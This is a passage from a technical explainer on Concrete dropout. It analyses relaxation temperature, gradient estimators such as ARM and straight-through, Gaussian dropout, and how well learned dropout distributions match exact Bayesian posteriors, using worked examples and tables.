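In the layer with 1,000 inputs, the pathwise estimator with t = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.13, about a tenth that of the score-function estimator with a baseline. This advantage depends on having many units, each with a small effect. In the two-input layer from earlier sections, with a target of 2.5 and p = 0.1, the pathwise estimator is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 77, compared with 48 for the plain score-function estimator.

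The relaxation also biases the gradient. In the two-input layer, the slope of the average squared error is 9.6 with on-or-off masks but about 6.7 with relaxed ones. The slopes differ because a half-dropped unit can produce an output between the extremes, closer to the target. Maddison and colleagues note that such gradients are biased for the discrete network, though unbiased for the relaxed one. A lower temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance.

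Experiments on other networks with on-or-off units suggest that the relaxation is a good choice but not the only workable one. Jang and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits with 200 such units. Its test loss was 112.2 with the score-function estimator, 109.7 with a version with a more elaborate baseline, and 105.0 with the relaxation. Maddison and colleagues compared the relaxation with strong score-function methods on similar tasks. The score-function methods generally did better for models with linear layers, and the relaxation did better for models with non-linear ones.

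### The layer step by step

The code that Gal and colleagues published wraps an ordinary layer and adds one trainable number to it, the log odds of p. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start the log odds at a random value between −2 and 0, which corresponds to a dropout rate between 0.12 and 0.5.
2. On each pass, compute p from the log odds and draw a separate u for every input of every example.
3. Compute z with t = 0.1. A tiny constant inside each logarithm prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero.
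4. Multiply each input by 1 − z, then divide by 1 − p.
5. Apply the layer's weights, offset and non-linear function.
6. Add the layer's weight and entropy terms to the loss, with coefficients l²/(τN) and 2/(τN).
7. Backpropagate, and update the weights and the log odds in the same optimisation step.

Multiplying the objective in the previous section by 2/τ gives the coefficients in step 6 and turns the regression loss into the mean squared error. According to the code's documentation, users should leave out the factor of 2 for classification. Concrete dropout takes negligibly more computation than ordinary dropout.

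The layer uses relaxed masks in the likelihood term but computes the entropy term for on-or-off masks. Maddison and colleagues warn against a similar mixture in models with hidden discrete variables. If the samples are relaxed but the KL divergence stays discrete, the objective may no longer be a lower bound, and long training can overfit to the mismatch. They recommend relaxing both. Losing the bound matters less for Concrete dropout, because the quasi-KL divergence had already removed it.

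Gal and colleagues offer two interpretations of the mixture. In the first, the real model has on-or-off masks, and the relaxation is only a way to obtain gradients. In the second, the relaxed noise is part of the model, and the KL term is an approximation that is accurate only at low temperatures. The second interpretation fits the published code better because the code also uses relaxed masks for prediction.

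Later implementations vary in where they put these layers and what they optimise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, each of the network's eight blocks has three Concrete dropout layers, and one more acts on the encoded geometry. The gamma-ray study trains on the likelihood alone after a warm-up of 5,000 epochs (passes through the data). This removes the entropy term, so nothing stops any dropout rate that is still trainable then from falling towards zero.

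### Gaussian dropout

Variational Gaussian dropout avoids the relaxation by using noise that is already continuous. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) write its random multiplier as 1 + √α · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Setting α = p/(1 − p) gives this multiplier the same mean and variance as an on-or-off mask divided by 1 − p. A dropout rate of 0.1 corresponds to α ≈ 0.11, and a rate of 0.5 to α = 1. The pathwise estimator applies directly and is unbiased, and there is no temperature to choose.

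The method learns α by maximising an ELBO with a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. With this prior, the KL divergence doesn't depend on the average weights, so for a fixed α the method reduces to ordinary Gaussian dropout. The divergence has to be approximated, and Kingma and colleagues use

−KL ≈ constant + 0.5 log α + 1.161α − 1.502α² + 0.586α³

They also had a practical reason to cap α at 1, which caps the dropout rate at 0.5. Larger values led to poor local optima, and training rarely escaped them because the gradients were so noisy. In their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, learning α matched or beat fixed rates on classification error. The gain was greatest in small networks, where the learned rates were much lower than in large ones.

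Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on α. They wrote each weight as θ + σε and trained θ and σ separately, with α = σ²/θ². The slope of the weight with respect to θ is then 1 instead of the noisy 1 + √α · ε. They also approximated the KL divergence accurately for every α. When each weight had its own α, many α values grew so large that their weights were effectively always off and could be deleted. Deleting them cut the parameter count of small digit classifiers by a factor of up to 280, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

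*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) showed that generally no such distribution exists. The log-uniform prior is improper because the area under 1/|w| is infinite, so no constant can make the probabilities add up to one. Some improper priors still lead to a proper posterior, but this one does not if the likelihood is continuous and above zero at w = 0, as it is in standard networks, because the product of prior and likelihood still has infinite area near that point.

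If all the weights of an input share the same noise, as in ordinary dropout, the KL divergence is infinite unless the prior applies only to the noise, and in that case the weights are not regularised. Hron and colleagues conclude that the method is better understood as a form of penalised training. Concrete dropout uses a proper Gaussian prior, so its posterior does exist, even though the KL divergence to it is undefined.

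Gal and colleagues did not compare Concrete dropout with Gaussian dropout in their experiments, because earlier work had found that Gaussian dropout performed poorly when α was learned. According to Gal's thesis, the two kinds of noise perform about equally well when the rate is tuned by hand, so the poor performance may come from how the method learns α.

### Methods that keep the mask on or off

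The straight-through method compromises by using a true on-or-off mask to compute the loss and the slope of the relaxed mask to compute the gradient. In the digit model of Jang and colleagues, this gave a test loss of 111.5, against 105.0 for the fully relaxed version. Maddison and colleagues object that nobody has shown straight-through gradients to be the gradients of any loss function. The method also needs a temperature for the backward pass, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a paper on lower-variance estimators, notes that small temperatures give low bias but high variance.

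Learnable Bernoulli dropout uses no relaxation at all. Boluki, Ardywibowo and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning*, estimate the slope with a method called augment-REINFORCE-merge (ARM), which Yin and Zhou (2018), in *ARM*, developed for networks with on-or-off units. It draws one uniform number u per unit and makes two masks from it. Mask A keeps the unit if u > p, and mask B keeps it if u < 1 − p. The slope with respect to the log odds of keeping the unit is

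E[(f(A) − f(B)) · (u − ½)]

Suppose a single unit has p = 0.1, with a loss of 1 when it is on and 2 when it is off. For u between 0.1 and 0.9, the masks agree and the estimate is zero. For u below 0.1, only mask A drops the unit, so the loss difference is 1 and u − ½ averages −0.45. For u above 0.9, only mask B drops it, so the loss difference is −1 and u − ½ averages 0.45. The product of the two factors averages 0.1 × (−0.45) + 0.1 × (−0.45) = −0.09 over all u, which is the exact slope.

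ARM's variance is low because its two masks share most of their entries, 80% of them at p = 0.1, so much of the loss cancels in the subtraction. For a single unit whose loss never changes sign, Yin and Zhou proved that ARM's worst-case variance is at most 16/25 that of the plain score-function estimator. In the layer with 1,000 inputs and a shared rate, ARM's standard deviation is about 1.7, close to that of the score-function estimator with a baseline but 13 times that of the relaxation. That example favours the relaxation because its loss is linear in the masks, which causes almost no bias. However, each ARM update needs the loss under two masks instead of one.

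Boluki and colleagues compared the two methods on a network with two hidden units, where they could compute the exact slope. ARM had no bias and a lower mean squared error than the Concrete estimator. They then tested three ways of learning the rate on larger networks, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. All figures are percentages:

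| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 PAvPU | CamVid overlap | CamVid PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable Bernoulli | 93.47 | 64.52 | 60.42 | 85.16 |
| Concrete | 92.72 | 59.97 | 55.95 | 83.81 |
| Gaussian | 91.16 | 52.71 | 54.85 | 85.02 |

PAvPU is the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, averaged here over several certainty thresholds. Overlap is the mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones.

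Learnable Bernoulli dropout leads in every column, but the table gives no error ranges, and better gradients may not explain the whole lead. The method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.11%, below Concrete dropout's, when all dropout layers shared one rate, so part of its advantage came from having more rates to adjust. The networks tested on CamVid were weak overall, and the ranking could be different in well-trained ones. Gal and colleagues reached an overlap of 67.4% with Concrete dropout in a network of the same type, 11 points more than it reached here.

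The relaxation may be a poor choice when the layer's inputs are zeros and ones. Boluki and colleagues tested this case with a recommender system whose inputs record which films a user liked. They used recall, a measure of how many of the user's other liked films appear in the top 20 recommendations. On the MovieLens dataset, recall was 39.95% with Learnable Bernoulli dropout and 37.19% with Concrete dropout. They suggest that on-or-off masks suit such data better because the masked inputs stay zeros and ones, whereas a relaxed mask turns some of them into fractions.

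## What does the relaxation temperature change?

In research on Bayesian neural networks, "temperature" refers to three unrelated numbers. The relaxation temperature t sets how close the masks of Concrete dropout lie to 0 and 1. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities, by one fitted number, which changes the stated confidence but not the masks. A "cold posterior" is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1. If one set of weights is four times as probable as another, T = 0.5 makes it sixteen times as probable. In the objective of Concrete dropout, this would amount to multiplying the entropy term by T, which lowers the learned rates. The relaxation temperature changes how much noise a given dropout rate produces and does not appear in the entropy term.

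### The spread of the mask

A mask entry z = sigmoid((logit p + logit u)/t), where t is the temperature, is close to 1 for a dropped unit and close to 0 for a kept one. At p = 0.5, the share of entries between 0.05 and 0.95 is tanh(1.47t), which is 15% at t = 0.1 and 75% at t = 2/3. The table also gives the average of z, and the variance of z as a percentage of the variance of an on-or-off mask with the same dropout rate.

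| t | Entries between 0.05 and 0.95, p = 0.5 | Relative variance, p = 0.5 | Average of z, p = 0.1 | Relative variance, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 90% | 0.101 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 57% | 0.127 | 68% |
| 2/3 | 75% | 47% | 0.145 | 61% |
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 0.184 | 50% |

For small t, the variance follows a simple rule:

1. Let m be the average of z. The variance is E[z²] − m², which equals m(1 − m) − E[z(1 − z)]. For an on-or-off mask, the last part is zero.
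2. The slope formula from the previous section, dz/dp = z(1 − z)/(t · p(1 − p)), turns the last part into t · p(1 − p) · dm/dp.
3. The average m differs from p only by an amount proportional to t², so dm/dp is close to 1.

For small t, the variance of a relaxed mask is about (1 − t) · p(1 − p), so relaxed masks vary less than true dropout masks. At t = 1 and p = 0.5, the sigmoid exactly undoes the logit, so z equals the uniform number u. Its variance is then 1/12, a third of the variance of an on-or-off mask, which is 1/4.

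A high temperature also shifts the average dropped share away from p. At t = 1 and p = 0.1, that average is 0.184, so an input keeps 0.816 of its value on average. The code divides by 0.9 to restore the mean, but this gives 0.907 of the original value instead of 1. At t = 0.1 the result is 0.999, and the difference is small enough to ignore. At p = 0.5 the average is correct at every temperature because the distribution of z is symmetric.

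In the two-input layer from earlier sections, raising the relaxation temperature t reduces the spread of the output. At p = 0.5, the output's standard deviation is 3.04 with on-or-off masks, and with relaxed masks it is 2.89 at t = 0.1, 2.09 at t = 2/3 and 1.76 at t = 1. At t = 0.1, a relaxed mask with p = 0.5 has the same spread relative to its mean as an on-or-off mask with a dropout rate of 0.47. At t = 2/3, the equivalent rate is 0.32.

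Training compensates for the weaker noise by raising the dropout rate. The rough calculation in the section on the objective balanced the entropy term against the harm that noise does to the likelihood, and gave p = 0.38 for 1,000 examples and 100 inputs. If all that harm comes from the variance of the mask, the rate rises to 0.39 at t = 0.1 and 0.44 at t = 2/3. This restores only part of the lost spread, and at t = 2/3 the mask's standard deviation is still about 79% of what on-or-off masks would give at their own best rate. Rates learned at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

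### Bias and variance of the gradient

A low temperature keeps the mask close to true dropout but makes the gradient noisy. For small t, the density of z between 0 and 1 is about t · p(1 − p)/(z(1 − z)). Multiplying it by the squared slope and integrating over z gives

E[(dz/dp)²] ≈ 1/(t · p(1 − p)) · ∫ z(1 − z) dz = 1/(6t · p(1 − p))

The slope of a single mask entry should average 1. At p = 0.1, its standard deviation is 1.3 at t = 2/3, 4.2 at t = 0.1 and 13.6 at t = 0.01.

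Shekhovtsov (2021), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, proved the general result that as the temperature t falls, the bias of the relaxed gradient shrinks in proportion to t, or to t² if the loss is linear in the mask, while the variance grows in proportion to 1/t. For a nonlinear loss, a tenfold cut in temperature removes about nine tenths of the bias but multiplies the variance by ten.

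The bias can be large enough to reverse the direction of training. In the two-input layer with a target of 2.5 and p = 0.1, the true slope of the squared error is 9.6. The average output contributes −20 to this slope because it is too high and falls as p rises, and the variance of the mask contributes 29.6. At t = 0.1, the relaxation removes about a tenth of the variance contribution, which explains the biased slope of 6.7 reported in the previous section. At t = 2/3, the slope is about −5.8, so gradient descent would raise the dropout rate when it should lower it.

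*Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) shows the same failure with a single on-or-off variable z and the loss (z − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 at z = 0 and 0.3025 at z = 1, so the probability q that z = 1 should fall to zero. With relaxed samples it did not. For small t, the relaxed average loss is about

0.2025 + 0.1q − t · q(1 − q)

The last term rewards values of z between 0 and 1 because they lie closer to 0.45 than either endpoint does. At t = 0.2, the minimum is at about q = 0.25, and q goes to zero only if t is below about 0.1. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) reports that a straight-through estimator also fails on this type of problem.

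Small biases also add up when a model uses many random steps. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) estimated how the expected position of a random walk depends on the probability of a step up, which was 0.4. The true slope is 2 per step. At a temperature of 1, the individual estimates lay close together, but their average moved further from the true slope with every step. The formulas above give a slope of about 1.37 per step at this setting, so the total is 63 too low after 100 steps.

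At an extremely low temperature, the gradient is almost always near zero but occasionally huge, so lowering the temperature that far doesn't solve the problem. At p = 0.1, about 9% of mask entries have a slope above 1 when t = 0.1, 1.3% when t = 0.01, and about one in two billion when t = 10⁻¹⁰. The KL term has no such noise and acts on the dropout rate at every step. Many training programs cap large gradients, which at a very low temperature would remove much of the likelihood's influence and leave the KL term to set the rate.

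BayesBiNN, by Meng, Bachmann and Khan, trains networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, and it gave good results in large experiments at t = 10⁻¹⁰. Shekhovtsov traced these results to a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ that the code added to the top and bottom of a fraction to avoid numerical errors. At this temperature the constant dominated the fraction, the parameters grew to around 10¹⁰, and the random noise no longer had any effect. The program was effectively running a deterministic algorithm whose result depended on neither the temperature nor the number of examples, so it was not solving the variational problem it was written for.

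One difficulty in Shekhovtsov's analysis doesn't apply to dropout. In a network whose units are on-or-off variables, the gradient for an early layer passes through the relaxation of every later layer, and the chance of a noticeable gradient falls as t to the power of the number of layers. In Concrete dropout, a layer's dropout rate affects only that layer's mask. Later masks multiply the signal, but the gradient doesn't pass through their sigmoids.

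### The mismatch in the objective

Maddison and colleagues warn that combining relaxed samples with a discrete KL term may not give a lower bound on the log evidence. A small example shows how the bound fails. Let z be a single switch with a prior probability of 0.5 for each state, and let the log likelihood be −50(z − 0.5)². Both states have a log likelihood of −12.5, so the log evidence is also −12.5. If q also gives each state a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is zero, and the objective with relaxed samples is −50 times the variance of the relaxed z. That is −11.3 at t = 0.1 and −5.9 at t = 2/3, both above the log evidence.

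One could instead treat the relaxed variable as the real model, but then the discrete KL term is too small. For a switch with p = 0.1 and a prior of 0.5, the discrete divergence is 0.37. If both distributions are relaxed at the same temperature, the divergence is 0.75, however low that temperature is, because changing t only rescales the number inside the sigmoid, which leaves the KL divergence unchanged. These figures don't apply directly to Concrete dropout, whose prior is on the weights and not on the masks, but they show that a low temperature alone doesn't make the relaxed divergence match the discrete one.

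Gal and colleagues interpret their objective in two ways, and both depend on a low temperature. In one, the low temperature keeps the bias of the gradient small. In the other, it justifies a KL term that treats every entry of the relaxed masks as 0 or 1. They leave a KL term for higher temperatures to future research.

How low the temperature must be depends on how finely one discretises. At t = 0.1 and p = 0.5, only 15% of mask entries lie more than 0.05 from both 0 and 1. But the quantised prior can use a grid as fine as the computer's number format, and in 32-bit arithmetic about 70% of entries would still differ from both 0 and 1. Reducing this share to 1% would take a temperature of about 0.001, at which the gradient noise is nine times larger. The approximation at t = 0.1 is therefore reasonable for masks that are nearly on or off, but it isn't exact on the grid that justified the KL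 term.

### Why 0.1 and not 2/3?

The published code fixes the temperature t at 0.1. Maddison and colleagues, whose distribution the code uses, recommend starting at about 2/3. They tested models with hidden binary variables on handwritten digits, and a grid search on the validation set gave best temperatures of 2/3 for the approximate posterior and 1/2 for the prior. Letting the two temperatures differ improved the results considerably.

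The theoretical guideline is to keep the temperature below 1/(n − 1) for a variable with n options, so that the density never has a peak in the interior. For two options the limit is 1, and any lower temperature gives a density that is highest at one or both ends. With more options, the temperatures that worked best in practice were well above the limit. The best temperature was 1 for four options, where the limit is 1/3, and 2/3 for eight options, where the limit is 1/7.

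An interior peak would let a relaxed variable carry a precise real number, which holds much more information than an on-or-off value. A network can learn to rely on that information and then perform worse when discrete variables replace the relaxed ones. This loss is called the integrality gap. Maddison and colleagues looked for it in a network that predicts the bottom half of a digit from the top half. At high temperatures, the units settled on interior values, and the discrete network performed worse than the relaxed one.

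The integrality gap is less of a danger in Concrete dropout because the mask carries no information about the input. The dropout rate is the same for every input, whereas the digit models compute a separate probability for each hidden variable from each image, so those variables can carry information about the image. This difference alone would permit a higher temperature in dropout than in the digit models, but two other differences explain why a lower temperature makes sense.

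One is the KL term. Maddison and colleagues used relaxed densities, so their objective was a valid bound for the relaxed model at any temperature, whereas the formula in Concrete dropout requires masks close to 0 and 1. The other is that dropout can tolerate noisier slopes, because every input of a layer and every example in a batch contributes to the gradient of a single rate. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, there are 100,000 mask entries. If they contributed equally and independently, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation at t = 0.1 from 4.2 to 0.013.

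Small networks average over fewer entries. Gal and colleagues found that optimisation took a very long time with layers of 50 units on a set of regression problems. They attributed this to the high variance of the gradient estimator. Not all instability comes from the temperature. Korsch and colleagues published a mathematically identical version of the layer that also uses t = 0.1 but takes the log odds of p as its direct input. They report more stable gradients than with the original code.

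No published experiment appears to vary t in Concrete dropout while keeping everything else the same, so the case for 0.1 rests on the arguments above and on practical experience. In *Robust Learning of Parsimonious Deep Neural Networks*, Guenter and Sideris (2023) learned a separate dropout rate for each unit to delete unneeded units. They report that 0.1 also worked well as a compromise between accuracy and sampling noise, even though a single unit's rate cannot average its gradient over a layer. They don't show results for other temperatures.

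Experiments on other problems suggest that a temperature of 0.1 is not always a safe choice. *CO-BED* (2023), which uses Bayesian methods to design experiments, compared several fixed temperatures and found that training was unstable at 0.1. Higher temperatures gave smoother training and higher estimates of how informative the chosen designs were. But the program trained on blends of designs and had to pick a single design when used, so part of the apparent gain may have come from this mismatch.

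Some software doesn't use the original temperature. One package on PyPI defaults to 0.1 for dense layers but 2/3 for convolutional layers. At p = 0.5, the convolutional default produces masks with about half the variance of true dropout, and the KL approximation is doubtful at that temperature.

### Lowering or learning the temperature

Annealing means starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training, so that early gradients are smooth and later masks are nearly binary. Jang and colleagues trained this way and found that many schedules worked well, as long as the final temperature stayed above zero. Shekhovtsov points out that their temperature went no lower than 0.5. Maddison and colleagues kept their temperatures fixed and did not find annealing important.

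Annealing to lower temperatures can fail. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) describes models that needed a minimum temperature because the gradients diverged below it. Even with this minimum, occasional extreme gradients would have ruined training without clipping. In Concrete dropout, annealing would also change the variance of the masks during training. Lowering t from 2/3 to 0.1 at p = 0.5 nearly doubles this variance, so the weights and dropout rates would have to adjust to growing noise.

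One could also learn t by gradient descent. Jang and colleagues note that in their models a learned temperature acts as a form of entropy regularisation, since the network can use it to adjust the confidence of its samples. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* cites Andriyash and colleagues, who found that adding a simple entropy term to other methods could match the apparent gains from tuning the temperature.

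Learning t with the current Concrete dropout objective would defeat the purpose of the method. The KL term doesn't depend on t, and the likelihood usually improves when the masks are less noisy, so training would keep raising the temperature. At t = 10 and p = 0.5, every mask entry is close to 0.5, and the mask variance is 0.002 instead of 0.25. The network would be almost deterministic, but the objective would still give it the full entropy reward for a dropout rate of 0.5. Gal and colleagues suggest that t could be tuned within their variational framework, but this would require a KL term that accounts for the shape of the relaxed masks.

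A similar loophole can appear when a network computes its own dropout rates. *UGOD* (2026), a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from a few photographs, drops parts of the scene with a probability that depends on their estimated uncertainty. It uses a relaxed mask but blocks the gradient from the mask to the uncertainty estimate, because training could otherwise inflate the estimate just to raise the dropout rate.

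### Relaxed or hard masks

Training with hard masks avoids distorting the likelihood term, but it doesn't avoid the noise that comes with a low temperature. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) states that the straight-through method, which trains with hard masks, avoids the steep trade-off between bias and variance. Shekhovtsov's proof contradicts this for the variance, which still grows in proportion to 1/t as the temperature t falls. If the loss is linear in the mask, the leading term of the variance is the same as for fully relaxed masks. The bias differs from that of relaxed masks, because with hard masks it disappears at low temperatures only if the loss is at most quadratic.

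*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) removes much of this noise by averaging the slope over all values of the random number u that give the same hard mask. This keeps the gradient's mean the same but reduces its variance, so lower temperatures become usable. For a dropout mask, as t approaches zero, half of the total slope comes from values of u just above the threshold and half from values just below it. The average slope is then 1/(2p) for a dropped unit and 1/(2(1 − p)) for a kept one. At p = 0.1 these are 5 and 0.56, with a standard deviation of 1.3, whereas without the averaging the standard deviation grows without limit. In the two-input layer, where the loss is quadratic, this estimator would give the correct average slope of 9.6.

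With more than two options, the average has no simple formula and needs extra random samples. According to *Beyond ReinMax*, this makes the method about three times slower than the alternatives. In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov require the gradient to be exact for every linear loss, a requirement the relaxation doesn't meet. They derive the lowest-variance estimators that do meet it, and report that these match or beat existing estimators. Guenter and Sideris avoid the temperature by using the gradient with respect to a unit's outgoing weights to estimate the effect of switching the unit off. This estimate is most accurate for units with small weights, so for units with large weights they suggest running the network with the unit on and off. None of these estimators has become part of the standard Concrete dropout layer.

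At prediction time, the user can keep the relaxed masks or replace them with hard ones. Maddison and colleagues evaluate their models with discrete variables because they want to train discrete models. Gal and colleagues' code keeps the relaxed masks, so the network has the same kind of noise in prediction as in training.

At t = 0.1, switching from relaxed to hard masks raises the variance that a single layer adds by only about 11% and the standard deviation by about 5%. At t = 2/3 and p = 0.5, the switch more than doubles the variance, and uncertainty estimates calibrated with relaxed masks would become too wide.

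Switching from relaxed to hard masks after training can also change the average prediction. At t = 2/3 and p = 0.1, the relaxed masks in the published code multiply each input by 0.95 on average, and training adapts the weights to this. Hard masks multiply each input by 1 on average. In a stack of ten such layers with no offsets and with ReLU, a common non-linearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, the switch would scale the signal up by a factor of roughly 1.7. At t = 0.1 the factor would be about 1.01. Turning dropout off for a single fast prediction causes the same shift, because it also leaves the inputs unscaled.

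## How close is the learned distribution to the exact posterior?

For most neural networks, nobody can compute the exact posterior to compare with the distribution that dropout learns. Linear regression is an exception because a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise make the posterior Gaussian. With a single weight and hard masks, the best dropout rate has a simple formula.

### One weight

Suppose y = wx plus noise of known precision τ, and the prior on w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/l². The posterior is then Gaussian with variance s² and mean μ:

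s² = 1/(τ Σx² + l²)

μ = s² · τ Σxy

Dropout sets w to 0 with probability p and to M with probability 1 − p. The best M and p follow in four steps:

1. For any value of w, the negative log likelihood plus the prior's penalty l²w²/2 equals (w − μ)²/(2s²) plus a constant. This is the negative logarithm of the posterior density.
2. Averaging over the two values of w and subtracting the entropy gives the objective, multiplied by N and without constants: (1 − p)(M − μ)²/(2s²) + pμ²/(2s²) − H(p).
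3. M appears only in the first term, which is zero at M = μ. The best M is therefore the exact posterior mean.
4. Let z = μ/s, the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation. (In this section z no longer stands for a mask.) What remains is pz²/2 − H(p), and its slope is zero when

p = 1/(1 + exp(z²/2))

The learned variance of w is p(1 − p)μ², which is p(1 − p)z² times the exact variance s². The last column of the table gives the probability, under the exact posterior, that w lies within two learned standard deviations of the learned mean. For a correct Gaussian approximation, this probability would be 95%.

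| z | Learned rate p | Learned variance / exact variance | Exact probability of the learned interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 12% |

The variance ratio peaks at about 0.45, near z = 1.76. The learned mean, (1 − p)μ, is also too close to zero by 38% at z = 1 and 12% at z = 2.

The ratio falls towards zero as z becomes very small or very large. When z is small, μ is close to zero and the two possible values of w nearly coincide. With no data, μ is exactly zero and the learned distribution has no spread, although the exact posterior is as wide as the prior. When z is large, p shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2), much faster than the exact variance does. For example, if z = 2 and the prior is weak, adding a second dataset identical to the first halves the exact variance but reduces the learned variance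 to about a sixth of its previous value.

With a fixed rate and regulariser, dropout learns the same distribution from a dataset as from many copies of it, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They add that Concrete dropout improves the approximation as data accumulate but offers no guarantee about its error relative to exact inference. In the one-weight model, the relative error can be large even as both variances go to zero.

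### A choice between two points

The odds of dropping the weight, p/(1 − p) = exp(−z²/2), equal the posterior density at zero divided by the posterior density at μ. Dropout therefore sets the weight to zero or to its mode, μ, with probabilities proportional to the posterior density at those two points. This follows from the quasi-KL divergence, which, as Hron and colleagues showed, compares q with the target only at the points where q places probability.

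The learned rate is not a sound probability that the weight is zero, either. A prior that takes this possibility seriously is the "spike and slab", which gives some probability to exactly zero and spreads the rest over a continuous distribution. Gal's thesis considers dropout as a stand-in for the posterior under such priors. If the spike has half the prior probability and the slab is the Gaussian above, the exact odds of a zero weight are

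exp(−z²/2) × (prior standard deviation / posterior standard deviation)

Dropout's odds lack the second factor. At z = 3, with a posterior ten times narrower than the prior, the exact probability of a zero weight is 10%, and the learned dropout rate is 1.1%. They differ because the exact calculation averages the likelihood over all the values in the slab, most of which fit the data badly, whereas dropout compares zero only with the value that fits best.

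### Several weights with one rate

Concrete dropout normally learns one rate per layer, so weights that the data determine well share a rate with weights that they hardly determine. The calculation stays simple if the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two different inputs add up to zero over the dataset. The weights are then independent in the posterior, and the best M is again the posterior mean. The part of the objective that depends on p becomes p Σz_i²/2 − K · H(p), so the mean of z² sets the rate:

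p = 1/(1 + exp(mean of z² / 2))

For example, two weights with a posterior mean of 1 and posterior standard deviations of 5 and 0.25 have z values of 0.2 and 4. The mean of z² is 8.02, and p is 0.018. Each weight's learned standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times its mean, which is 0.13 for both, although the exact ones differ by a factor of twenty. The weight with the wider posterior gets 0.07% of its exact variance, and the other gets 28%. Giving each weight its own rate would not solve the problem, because the learned variances would then be about 1% and 0.5% of the exact ones.

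Correlated inputs add a further error because dropout's masks are independent. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal, as when two sensors measure the same thing. It is fitted to five observations at x = (1, 1), with a noise standard deviation of 1, an average output of 2, and a prior with l = 1. These data constrain only the sum of the two weights. The exact posterior gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.43 and the difference a standard deviation of 1.41. The best dropout solution, with p = 0.067 and M = (0.94, 0.94), gives both a standard deviation of 0.33.

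For the new input (1, 1), the learned spread is therefore about three quarters of the exact one. For (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the data, it is less than a quarter. Because the masks are independent, they cannot leave the difference between the two weights uncertain while keeping their sum precise.

### Why larger networks can behave differently

The learned variance is always too small in the one-weight model, but it can be far too large in a model with many redundant weights. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analysed a linear network that adds up K weights to predict a single number, with a fixed dropout rate p. Training on the squared error, without weight decay, makes all the weights equal. If the observations have mean ȳ, the variance of the output is

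K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

In this formula, the variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the square of the target, but not on the number of observations or their noise. Converting a temperature target from degrees Celsius to kelvins, for example, turns 10 into 283 and multiplies the variance by about 800, although the measurement is equally uncertain on both scales.

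Verdoja and Kyrki tested the formula on networks with 500 weights and 3,200 observations with a mean of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when the standard deviation was 10. At a rate of 0.5, the formula gives 0.199, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249 respectively.

Their analysis assumes a fixed rate, but the objective of Concrete dropout can be applied to the same network. The table does this for hard masks, with l = 1 and the correct noise precision:

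| Noise standard deviation | Exact variance of the prediction | Variance at a fixed rate of 0.2 | Learned rate | Variance at the learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.49 | 0.195 |

Learning the rate makes the variance respond to the noise, as it should, but the variance is still about 200 times too large in the first row and 6 times too large in the second. The entropy term favors randomness in each of the 500 masks, and dropping a few units barely changes the sum. The exact posterior can keep the sum of the weights precise while each weight varies widely, but with independent masks, any randomness in the weights makes the sum vary too.

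The spread of a deep network's predictions can change while their average and the dropout rates stay the same. Averaging L copies of a unit with independent masks divides the variance from that unit by L. Adding two units with the same activation h and output weights of 1 and −1 leaves the average prediction unchanged but adds a variance of 2p(1 − p)h². The formula for one weight therefore doesn't predict the dropout rate of a deep network.

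The offset in the last layer can change the spread of the predictions. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small non-linear network on noisy observations of a constant. With an offset in the last layer, all the weights went to zero, the offset took the value of the constant, and the predictions had no spread. Without the offset, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate. They also removed the offset in the reported tests on noise-free curves, where the spread rose and fell with the value of the function. This dependence on the function's value may therefore be weaker in ordinary networks, which usually have the offset. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since non-linear layers after the last mask can reduce the dependence.

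### Point masses and artificial modes

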